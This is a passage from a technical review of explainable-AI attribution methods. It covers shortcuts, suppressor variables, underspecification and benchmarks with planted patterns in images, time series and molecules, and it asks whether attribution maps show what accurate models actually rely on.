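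The argument also works for AUROC, with the highest AUROC reachable from R as the ceiling. Both ceilings apply to expected performance, so a model can exceed them by chance on a small test set. For example, a model that only follows the 80% shortcut gets at least 19 of 20 test photographs right about 7% of the time.

Nobody knows A(R) for ordinary photographs. A developer could paint out the trees, train a network on what remains and find that it gets 85% right, which would suggest that A(R) is at least about 85%. But a better network might extract more from the same pixels, so this experiment can only give a lower limit, and the guarantee requires an upper one. Experimenters can get an upper limit if they control the labels, as Zhou and colleagues did by randomly reassigning the labels of their bird photographs. For any number of classes, they choose a probability for turning each class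 into each other class, and the largest of these probabilities is the highest expected accuracy for a model that ignores the planted alteration. This limit was 50% for the coin-toss labels in their main experiment, so a model with an expected accuracy of 95% must depend on the altered region for at least (0.95 − 0.50)/0.50 = 90% of photographs.

Even then, the bound doesn't rule out that the model uses only a small part of S, or that it uses other things as well.

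### Redundant patterns

If an input contains two patterns and either one settles the answer, a model may learn only one of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *AttributionLab* with a training set of just two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The researchers designed each object to be enough to identify its image's class, and the trained network classified both images correctly. They then split each image into two versions, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified all of the edge objects correctly, but only half of the central ones.

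Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the network completely ignored the central objects may go a little too far. The network was right on one of two central objects, so it gave both the same answer, but its scores for them could still have differed, and it had never seen an image with an empty edge. The experiment is also tiny, and the 100% accuracy was measured on the training images. Still, one counterexample refutes the assumption that a network with perfect accuracy has learned everything its designers planted.

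The bound explains why higher accuracy would not have shown that a model uses the central object. The edge object is part of R and is enough to determine the answer, so A(R) = 1 and no model can exceed it. If we instead treat both objects together as the decisive pattern, R contains only the background and A(R) = 0.5, so high accuracy proves that a model uses at least one of the two objects. Similarly, a molecular model with a near-perfect score could have learned only one of two substructures that always occur together.

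Redundancy can also occur inside a single object. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that distinguishes squares from circles could be using the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. They therefore set the weights of their networks by hand instead of training them. One of these networks, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, identifies the most common of several colours in an image by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch adds one to a count, so they all matter equally. This establishes what the network relies on, but nobody would use such a network in practice. Zhang and colleagues accept that judging explanation methods only on such networks could be biased, and propose them as a sanity check that can show a method fails but can't prove that it works.

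### Shortcuts

A shortcut is in effect a redundant pattern that nobody labelled, and a model can use it together with the labelled one. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on dog and bird pictures that it could classify by either the animal or the background. For such a network, a map that highlights only one of the two is incomplete.

In those pictures the animal is sufficient, so a model could ignore the background without losing accuracy. Often the labelled pattern is not sufficient, and then the most accurate model has to use the shortcut. Suppose that the canopy is sharp enough to identify in 80% of aerial photographs and too blurred in the rest, and that the pasture matches the answer 80% of the time, as before. A model that uses only the trees has to guess on the blurred photographs, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90%. A model that uses the pasture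 when the canopy is blurred gets 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 96%. Any model with accuracy above 90% must therefore rely on something other than the trees.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to diagnose skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patients that the photographs didn't show. If so, the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, but there will be no ink if the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient. Shortcuts can also raise AUROC. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues trained cat-and-dog classifiers on photographs with a watermark that appeared mostly on dogs. These classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.92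 on similar photographs, compared with 0.90 for classifiers trained and tested without watermarks.

### Suppressors

In a task with a suppressor, the most accurate model relies on an unlabelled feature that doesn't even predict the answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example with two features. The answer y is +1 or −1, equally often, and

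x1 = y + d, x2 = d,

where d is noise that has nothing to do with y. Here x1 could be the greenness of a tree's crown, distorted by haze, and x2 the colour of a strip of road, which varies only with the haze. Since x2 by itself is no better than a coin toss, the label contains only x1.

Let d follow the standard normal distribution. A model that uses only x1 does best by answering +1 when x1 is positive and −1 when it is negative. When y is +1, the model is right if d is greater than −1, which happens 84% of the time. By symmetry, its accuracy is the same when y is −1. The gradient of its score is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so a gradient map puts all its mass on x1, the input that carries the label. A model that computes x1 − x2 cancels the noise and recovers y exactly, so it is always right. But its gradients are 1 and −1, so after taking absolute values the map puts only half its mass on x1.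 Accuracy has risen from 84% to 100%, while agreement has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Models between these two remove some of the noise. A model that computes x1 − b × x2 outputs y + (1 − b) × d, and its share of gradient mass on x1 is 1/(1 + b).

| b | Accuracy | Gradient mass on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 90.9% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 99.997% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

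Across these five models, agreement falls with every gain in accuracy, even though each map describes its model correctly. The fall would be steeper if x2 recorded the haze at a third of its strength (x2 = d/3). The perfect rule would then be x1 − 3 × x2, and only a quarter of the gradient mass would be on x1.

The bound applies here too, but to the unlabelled feature, x2. No model can exceed 84% accuracy without x2, so any model that does must rely on it.

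Suppressors are probably common. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may need to use a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the subject could be suppressors in photographs.

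### Whether a suppressor counts as important

Researchers disagree about whether x2 deserves any credit. Haufe and colleagues think it doesn't. They want explanation methods to have the "statistical association property", meaning that a method marks a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the answer. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) contains an earlier version of this definition and a benchmark on which many popular methods did poorly.

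Their main argument is about how people use attribution maps. A doctor who sees that age has a high score may conclude that the disease is linked to age. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model could be using sex to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature. The auditor can't tell which from the score alone. In the example, changing x2 in the real world would not change y, so intervening on x2 would be useless.

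Haufe and colleagues also object to the usual way of checking a map, which is to remove or scramble the highlighted features and see whether performance drops. If a tester shuffles the values of x2 among the inputs, the perfect model subtracts the wrong noise and its accuracy falls from 100% to 76%. A map that highlights x2 therefore passes the test, but they think the test has the same fault as the map, since neither accounts for how the data arose.

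Their most radical argument is that it isn't clear what "using a feature" means. The model's output, x1 − x2, is exactly y, so it is statistically independent of x2. If the haze got thicker, x1 and x2 would change together and the output would stay the same. That is correct, but reliance concerns the effect of changing one part of the input while holding the rest fixed. If y = +1 and we add 2 to x2 alone, the output drops from 1 to −1 and the answer flips, so the model does rely on x2 in this sense.

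Those who equate importance with use would give x2 credit for that reason. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes a consensus that a feature's importance should at least be related to its predictive power, and cites a 2020 definition by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, under which a feature is important if the model performs worse without it. x2 meets this definition because accuracy can't exceed 84% without it. The axioms behind integrated gradients also require a method to give a feature some credit if changing that feature alone changes the prediction. Being "true to the model," as Chen and colleagues use the phrase, requires giving such a feature credit too.

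x2 carries a great deal of information about y once x1 is known, so it is also misleading to call x2 uninformative about y. Suppose x1 is 0.5. Then d is −0.5 if y is +1, and 1.5 if y is −1, so x2 determines y. x1 is a collider, a variable with two separate causes (here y and d), and knowing a collider's value creates an association between its causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression and this collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

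Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that there is no universally correct definition of importance, and set out several that answer different questions. Applied to the example, with a model that computes x1 − x2, their definitions give:

| Kind of relevance | Question | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Is the feature associated with y on its own? | yes | no |
| Conditional | Does it add information about y when the other feature is known? | yes | yes |
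| Risk-based | Would the best possible model do worse without it? | yes | yes |
| Functional | Does the model's output change if this feature alone changes? | yes | yes |
| Causal | Would changing it in the real world change y? | no | no |

The two camps differ only over which row should count as importance. The last row is a warning to both that even the labelled feature is causally irrelevant, since tinting a tree's crown green doesn't make it a kahikatea. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if they aim at the same kind of relevance.

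This seems the right way to settle most of the dispute, and Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They accept that people have different needs, and that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. The functional row is the relevant one for judging whether accurate models rely on the labelled pattern. By that standard, the perfect model relies on both features, so a benchmark that labels only x1 gives a faithful map of the model half marks.

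The statistical association property also works poorly for tasks in which features are informative only in combination. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with three features, s + d, t − d and d, where s, t and d are independent noise and y is +1 if s and t have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The best model uses the third feature to recover s and t from the other two, so the third feature is a suppressor. The paper counts the non-zero score that gradients generally give it as an error, and proposes a method, PatternLocal, that scores it zero. However, knowing s doesn't help predict y unless t is also known, so s + d and t − d aren't associated with y on their own either. Under a literal reading of the property, none of the three features would get credit, although a model can classify the inputs perfectly with them. The definition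 would have to cover groups of features to avoid this, and Wilming and colleagues already acknowledged in 2023 that non-linear tasks need clearer definitions.

Some methods give x2 a score of zero in the two-feature example. The simplest, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The perfect model's output is y, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many methods and found that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around a single input) all give suppressors non-zero scores when the noise is correlated. The methods that gave suppressors a score of zero all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

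### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

When several patterns predict equally well, something other than accuracy must determine which ones a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on unseen data from the same source as the training data. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices made in training. They found that changing only the seed can produce models that rely on different shortcuts.

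They distinguish this from cases like the surgical ink, where using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the data and we would expect every network trained the same way to have the same defect. With underspecification, one training run may produce a model that uses the trees and the next a model that uses the pasture, and the two can't be distinguished by the usual accuracy test. Bang and colleagues' three smile detectors may be an example, since they were about equally accurate but their maps highlighted different parts of the face.

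Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name "Rashomon effect", which Leo Breiman took in 2001 from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type whose error is close to the best. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) presents a method for finding the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among these models. A model's reliance on a feature is its error after that feature is shuffled, divided by its original error. For example, a data set might contain two identical copies of a feature that matches a balanced label 90% of the time. A model that uses only the first copy has an error of 10%, which rises to 50% if we shuffle that copy and stays at 10% if we shuffle the other. A model that uses only the second copy is just as accurate, with the results reversed. Reliance on either copy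 therefore ranges from 1 (none) to 5 among equally accurate models.

An empirical example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) reports that for every model of COMPAS that used race, there was an almost equally accurate one that didn't. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) examined whole sets of good models for predicting reoffending within two years, using data on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Some good logistic models and some good decision trees did not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models where prior criminal history was not, which suggests that the two features can partly stand in for each other.

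The existence of an accurate model that uses race is poor evidence about what a different model uses, but this doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. A model that doesn't use race may still be unfair, because criminal history may contain some of the same information.

More recent studies have compared neural networks that differ only in their random seed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks on data from each of five online courses. The importance scores varied widely between networks, and much less when only the explanation method's seed changed. The results in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) are more mixed. On two small data sets, changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement between explanations than changing the explanation method's seed, but on two larger ones the explanation method's seed mattered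 more. So two explanations can differ because the models rely on different features or because the explanation method is partly random, and each possibility has to be tested separately.

Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, which may also be more accurate than any of them. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* points out that there may also be many equally good combinations, which would raise the same problem again.

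Higher accuracy narrows the range of how much a model may depend on the decisive pattern only if the shortcut sometimes gives a different answer. When the pasture matches the answer in 80% of photographs, a model with 90% accuracy may depend on the trees for 50% to 100% of photographs, and a model with 99% accuracy for 95% to 100%. If the pasture always matched the answer, the range would be 0% to 100% even for a model that never made a mistake.

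## How explanation methods can misreport what a model uses

When accuracy can't determine which pattern a model learned, an attribution map may not determine it either. If a map puts little weight on the trees, the kahikatea network may ignore them, or it may depend on them and the map is wrong. The agreement score is low in both cases. High agreement is just as hard to interpret, because trees are dark, rough-edged shapes on smooth pasture, and a method that favours conspicuous shapes would highlight them whatever the network had learned.

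### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In one of the best-known successes of attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier of horses and cars with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. This suggested that the method had revealed what the network had learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled test of that conclusion, by checking whether the maps also highlight a watermark that is unrelated to the class.

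They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the class-dependent version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, a pale translucent logo at the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of each class had it. The last version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three:

| Watermarks in training | AUROC, class-dependent test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks |
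|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-dependent networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped indicating the class, so they must have relied on it.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test photographs, with and without the watermark, and computed maps by five methods. These were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which sends a signal from the output back to the pixels. They divided the average attribution per watermark pixel by the average over the whole image, so an evenly spread map scores 1. The averages for watermarked cats were:

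| Method | Class-dependent training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace edge filter (ignores the model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Clark and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in these scores that a factor accounts for. The R² for whether the watermark was visible was 0.45 to 0.67, depending on the method, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for whether it had been class-dependent or balanced in training. With all three kinds of training pooled, the R² for training rises to between 0.08 and 0.31, mostly because the networks trained without a watermark gave the highest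 scores. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, or how much something stands out in the test image, influences the maps most.

Reversing the colour code, so that 1 is the darkest value and 0 the brightest, supports this. The pictures are the same, and networks trained on the reversed code performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now attributed less to the watermarked area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training. This makes sense for integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. A pale logo is far from a baseline of zero in the usual code but close to it in the reversed one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the logo, perhaps because of its sharp edges.

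A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on photographs whose brightness was linked to the class had an AUROC of 0.97 on photographs with that link and 0.64 on photographs without it, so they relied heavily on brightness. Yet for every method except Deconvolution, attribution to the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test photograph was.

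### How far the watermark result goes

Clark and colleagues compared the maps with the watermark's role in the training data, not with its effect on each network's output. The difference matters most for the networks trained without watermarks, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on plain photographs to 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the dogs did. The watermark therefore changed their scores, and it probably pushed them towards "cat", since AUROC fell most when the watermark was mainly on dogs. These networks relied on the watermark in the sense used here, even though it had carried no information in training, so the very high attribution to it may be at least partly faithful.

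The comparison between class-dependent and balanced networks is stronger evidence against the explanation methods. The balanced networks had an AUROC of 0.89 on all three test sets, so the logo had little overall effect on how they ranked cats and dogs. Integrated gradients still gave the logo 1.72 times the average attribution, compared with 1.89 for networks that depended on it. This attribution may be defensible, though, because a balanced network may use the logo as a suppressor, to recover the picture underneath.

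Taking absolute values could also hide a difference between networks. Clark and colleagues removed the signs from all the maps before scoring them because they wanted to measure importance for either class. Suppose four watermark pixels each score +1, as evidence for "dog", in a class-dependent network, but score +1, −1, +1 and −1 in a balanced one. The absolute scores add up to 4 in both networks, but the signed scores add up to 4 in the first and 0 in the second. We can't tell from the published scores whether something like this happened, so it would be worth checking.

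The R² of 0.02 to 0.03 also makes the methods look slightly worse than they are. It covers all the test photographs, and the half without a watermark add a lot of variation unrelated to training. The published means and standard errors imply that among watermarked photographs alone, whether training was class-dependent or balanced accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. That difference is real, and all five methods get its direction right. But it would be little help to someone who has only one network, sees the watermark highlighted at nearly twice the average level, and has no network with balanced training to compare it with.

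The experiments used one small type of convolutional network for each task, with three convolutional layers, and each method's default settings. They didn't include Grad-CAM, plain gradient saliency, methods that cover parts of the image, or transformers. The results therefore show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that the model uses a shortcut when the map comes from one of the five methods tested, but not that every map mostly highlights whatever stands out. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted patterns, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may also inflate agreement scores in benchmarks.

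### Time series models with over 95% accuracy

Explanation maps for accurate models can also miss the labelled pattern. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) made artificial series, each a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. They added 1 to every cell in a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block was fixed in some versions and moved in others, and sometimes it covered only a few features or time steps. With seven kinds of background signal, this gave 70 data sets. They trained two recurrent networks (which read a series step by step), a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and applied ten explanation methods to them.

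The study reports results only for models with over 95% accuracy, so poor learning can't explain an inaccurate explanation map. But this restriction also means the study can't show whether maps identify the informative features better as model accuracy rises. Many combinations of network and explanation method failed to identify which features were informative at which time steps. Typically, the maps found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature at those steps, informative or not. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explanation method did.

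The low recall may not be misreporting. In the simplest version, with a fixed block and independent noise, a model that uses one informative cell is right 84% of the time, and a model that adds up three is right 96% of the time. The larger blocks had more than 875 informative cells, so a network could pass the 95% mark while ignoring almost all of them, and a faithful map of that network would have very low recall. Ismail and colleagues also note that a model may not need every informative feature.

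Highlighting uninformative features is harder to justify, because when the noise in different cells is independent, those features contain nothing that would help a model, even as suppressors. Ismail and colleagues also improved the maps without retraining the networks, using a procedure called temporal saliency rescaling. It blanks out each time step and records how much the whole map changes, then does the same for each feature at the steps that mattered, and multiplies the two results. For the temporal convolutional network, this raised gradient saliency's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 with a fixed block and from 0.23 to 0.34 with a moving one. Since the networks hadn't changed, at least part of the original disagreement must have come from the explanation method.

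In another test, Ismail and colleagues gave a network handwritten digits as one series of 784 steps, two series of 392 steps each, or 28 series of 28 steps each. The maps were readable for the single series and much harder to read for the others. The researchers conclude that the methods break down when an input has both a time axis and a feature axis, and say the mathematical reason is unknown.

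Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they measure different things. *Time to Focus* (2022) concluded that most attribution methods can identify significant features in time series, using tests that included covering up parts of the data. It also found that the maps depended strongly on the model, which is in some tension with the watermark result.

Removing data to test an explanation can also mislead, because, as Jang and colleagues showed in 2025, the effects of points removed together can cancel. If one point raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both changes nothing, and an explanation that correctly ranked both points at the top looks wrong. On a hospital data set for predicting deaths, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same after removal of the top 10% of points by the absolute value of their integrated-gradients scores. Ranking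 by signed scores instead lowered this to 85.5%, because the removed points tended to push the output the same way. When Jang and colleagues removed points one at a time and added up the changes, plain integrated gradients beat three newer methods, including one that had looked better than the unsigned version on the usual test.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared two ways of judging an explanation map: a removal test and agreement with a planted pattern. They planted one pattern in each noisy series of 150 steps. Both classes had the same kind of pattern, but it was either twice as strong or twice as long in one class. Nearly all their networks exceeded 90% accuracy. The two measures were only weakly correlated and often gave opposite results for which class had the better maps.

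One possible reason is the design. Suppose class 0 has a weak pulse and class 1 a strong one, and a map correctly highlights the weak pulse in a class 0 series. Replacing that pulse with zeros makes the series look even less like class 1, so the network may well still predict class 0, and the correct map would then fail the removal test. Replacing the weak pulse with a strong one would have been a fairer test.

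### Explanations across 30,000 networks

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, looked for a link between accuracy and explanation quality without using labelled patterns. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks for each of four image data sets. The networks had the same architecture, but their hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the optimiser, learning rate and spread of the initial weights) were chosen at random. They describe their method as intervening on hyperparameters and inputs, but their main analysis keeps the image fixed and varies only the hyperparameters.

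For each image, Karimi and colleagues measured how much changing a hyperparameter changed the prediction and the attribution map, and then correlated the two changes. Their ideal was an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, for which the correlation is perfect. They tested gradient saliency, a smoothed version of it, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM this way, separately for eight groups of networks ranging from the least to the most accurate.

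For gradient saliency and integrated gradients, the correlation generally rose with accuracy, but only to a moderate level. Karimi and colleagues then shuffled the predictions, recomputed the maps for them and measured the correlation again. The difference between the two correlations indicates how much of a hyperparameter's effect on the map passes through the prediction. By this measure, the methods were further from the ideal in more accurate networks. For smoothed gradients and Grad-CAM, hardly any of the effect seemed to pass through the prediction.

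Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because people are more likely to deploy the accurate models, but their ideal differs from faithfulness as defined here. Two kahikatea networks can make the same prediction from different cues, and faithful maps of them would differ. Accurate networks mostly give the same correct answers, so their predictions vary little, but the features they rely on may still vary a lot. We would then expect a weak link between map and prediction even from a perfect explanation method.

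So the study shows that hyperparameters can change a map considerably without a matching change in the prediction. It doesn't show that maps of better models are less faithful, and reliance would have to be measured to find out whether the changes in the maps reflect changes in what the model uses. Each network also had only 4,970 parameters, and even the best 1% reached only 50% to 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 97% to 98% on handwritten digits.

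### Changing the labelled region directly

The way to tell whether a model ignores the pattern or a map fails to show its use is to measure reliance without the map. With a labelled pattern, the procedure goes like this:

1. Copy each test input and replace the contents of the labelled region with contents from the other class, leaving everything else alone.
2. Run the model on both versions and record how much its score changes. The score is more informative than the final answer, which may stay the same while the score moves a long way.
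3. As a control, replace the region's contents with different contents from the same class, using the same editing method. If the score changes just as much, the model may be responding to the editing.
4. If the score barely changes in step 2, alter any suspected shortcut too, both alone and together with the pattern, in case either one is enough for the model.
5. Compute the map for the original input and compare its attribution to the region with the measured change and with the chance baseline.

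Here are four imaginary kahikatea networks, tested on photographs in which the trees cover 20% of the area, so that a random map would put 0.20 of its mass there:

| Network | Change in score, trees replaced by another species | Change in score, trees replaced by other kahikatea | Attribution mass on trees | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Relies on the trees, and the map fails to show it |
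| B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | No sign of reliance, so the low agreement is fair |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | No sign of reliance, but the map suggests it |
| D | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | May be reacting to the editing, so the test is inconclusive |

Networks A and B have the same agreement score for opposite reasons. B and C need step 4 as well, since green pasture alone may keep their scores high.

Clark and colleagues already had most of what this test requires. They ran every network on the same photographs with and without the watermark, so subtracting one output from the other would give the watermark's effect on each photograph. If the signed attribution to the watermarked area varied with that effect, the methods would be more faithful than the R² values suggest. If not, that would be much stronger evidence against them than a comparison of training sets can provide.

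### Unnatural inputs

The procedure's weakness, as with the grey squares discussed earlier, is that an edited input may be unlike anything the model has seen. Ismail and colleagues avoided this by replacing cells with new samples from the process that generated their data, which they knew because they had built it. The same fix isn't available for aerial photographs because nobody knows the process that generates them.

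*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows that the problem also affects explanation methods themselves. A simplified version of its example has two readings, x1 and x2, where x2 is always exactly half of x1. One forecasting model outputs x2. Another outputs

x2 + 0.5 × (x2 − 0.5 × x1).

The part in brackets is zero for every real series, so the two models always make the same forecast. But the gradient with respect to x1 is 0 for the first model and −0.25 for the second. In the preprint's own version of this test, all eight methods gave x1 a non-zero score for the second kind of model. The preprint counts this as an error, arguing that models that behave identically on real data should have identical explanations.

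That requirement is reasonable for someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on data like today's. But the second model does rely on x1 as defined here, since changing x1 alone would change its forecast. This reliance would matter once a faulty sensor broke the link between the two readings.

Replacing a feature with a realistic value can also hide a model's reliance on it. Some methods for time series, such as FIT and WinIT, draw the replacement from a second model that has learned which values are likely given the rest of the data. If kahikatea and green pasture always appear together, a similar method that removed the trees from a photograph would fill the gap with more kahikatea, and the score would hardly change even for a network that uses only the trees. Testing reliance on one of two cues that always occur together requires separating them, which is bound to produce an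 unusual photograph.

The control in step 3 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because kahikatea pasted next to green pasture is a familiar combination and another species in the same place is not. It is safer to include unfamiliar combinations in the training data, as FunnyBirds does with its incomplete birds, though the result then applies to a network trained on that broader data. Good enough pairs also make it possible to test whether the model relies on the labelled region without using a map. Maps are still useful for finding other regions to test, but given the watermark results, many of the regions they highlight may just be the most conspicuous things in the picture.

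## Tests with planted patterns in molecules, DNA and time series

Chemists who design drugs want to know which part of a molecule makes it bind to a protein, and they might look for the answer in a model that predicts binding accurately. They can rarely check that answer for a real protein, because nobody knows the full binding rule. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* by inventing the binding rules themselves.

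### Near-perfect models of invented binding rules

McCloskey and colleagues used 16 rules, each of which counts a molecule as binding if it contains certain fragments, lacks others, or both. They applied the rules to real molecules from ZINC, a database of compounds, and took equal numbers of molecules for every combination of fragments. For example, the data for the rule "fluoride and carbonyl" contain equal numbers of molecules with both fragments, only the fluoride, only the carbonyl, and neither, so neither fragment predicts the other.

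They trained two graph networks on each rule, a graph convolution network (GC) and a message passing network (MPNN). Both treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and build up a description of each atom from those around it. The maps came from integrated gradients, and the agreement score was the AUC over atoms, averaged over the test molecules. Some of the results were:

| Rule | GC, model AUROC | GC, agreement | MPNN, model AUROC | MPNN, agreement |
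|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

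The rules have one to four fragments, with four rules of each length. For the GC network, average agreement falls from 0.98 for rules with one fragment to 0.84 for rules with two or three, and 0.72 for rules with four. For the MPNN, it falls from almost 1 to about 0.8 and then 0.67. The models' own AUROC averages at least 0.98 at every length.

Either the networks had not learned the longer rules or the maps were wrong. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues took molecules that a network had classified correctly but whose maps highlighted the wrong atoms, and made small changes around those atoms. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. The researchers altered the ring atoms that its map had highlighted and put one more carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its probability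 dropped to 0.20. In another case, they changed a carbonyl irrelevant to the rule, and the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018.

They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high agreement score, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules. The likely cause is that chemists don't choose molecules at random. Balancing the fragments named in a rule doesn't balance the other features that tend to occur with them, so a network that has learned a slightly wrong rule can still do very well on test molecules from the same database.

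These edits test reliance directly, and they are good evidence that the maps showed something real. They are weaker evidence that low agreement identifies the bad models, because McCloskey and colleagues don't report a comparable search for failures on the rules with high agreement, or how many edits they tried before one worked. Even a network with an AUROC of 0.995 makes some mistakes, so a similar search might find a few for the phenyl rule too.

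### A complication in scoring the longer rules

The scoring may account for part of the decline. McCloskey and colleagues score molecules whether or not they satisfy the rule. For example, under the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", a molecule might have the amine but neither of the other two groups. The right answer is no because the ether and phenyl are missing, but a map can only score atoms that are present. The researchers had trained the networks to output 0.5 for the blank baseline, so by completeness the raw scores for this molecule must add up to about −0.5. The rule doesn't determine which atoms should carry that negative total, yet the agreement score is highest when the amine ranks above everything else.

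This situation is common for the longer rules. Of the eight equally frequent combinations of three fragments, seven include at least one fragment to label, and only one of those seven satisfies the rule. The situation doesn't arise for one-fragment rules, because the fragment determines the answer whenever it is present. So agreement could fall somewhat as rules get longer, even for networks that had learned every rule perfectly. This can't fully explain the lower agreement, since "fluoride and alcohol and no alkene" also needs two fragments at once and scores 0.93 and 0.90.

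### The ADRB2 test

McCloskey and colleagues also tested a rule that a chemist might propose. ADRB2 is a protein targeted by some asthma drugs, and one hypothesis is that molecules bind to it if they have a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen. They relabelled a collection of molecules by this hypothesis, giving 934 positives and 14,290 negatives, and trained a GC network on them. Its AUROC was 1.0, but its agreement was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from a random map.

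The maps consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen group. The rule covers nine atoms (six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen), so a map that ranked the nitrogen first and the other eight last would have an AUC of 1/9, or 0.11. A test on an edited molecule confirmed that the network relied mainly on the nitrogen group. The molecule no longer satisfied the rule, but the network still gave it a probability of 0.995, compared with 0.999 before the edit. In this collection the charged nitrogen was evidently almost enough to identify the positives, so the network could reach a perfect AUROC without checking for the rest of the pattern.

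### One fragment or several

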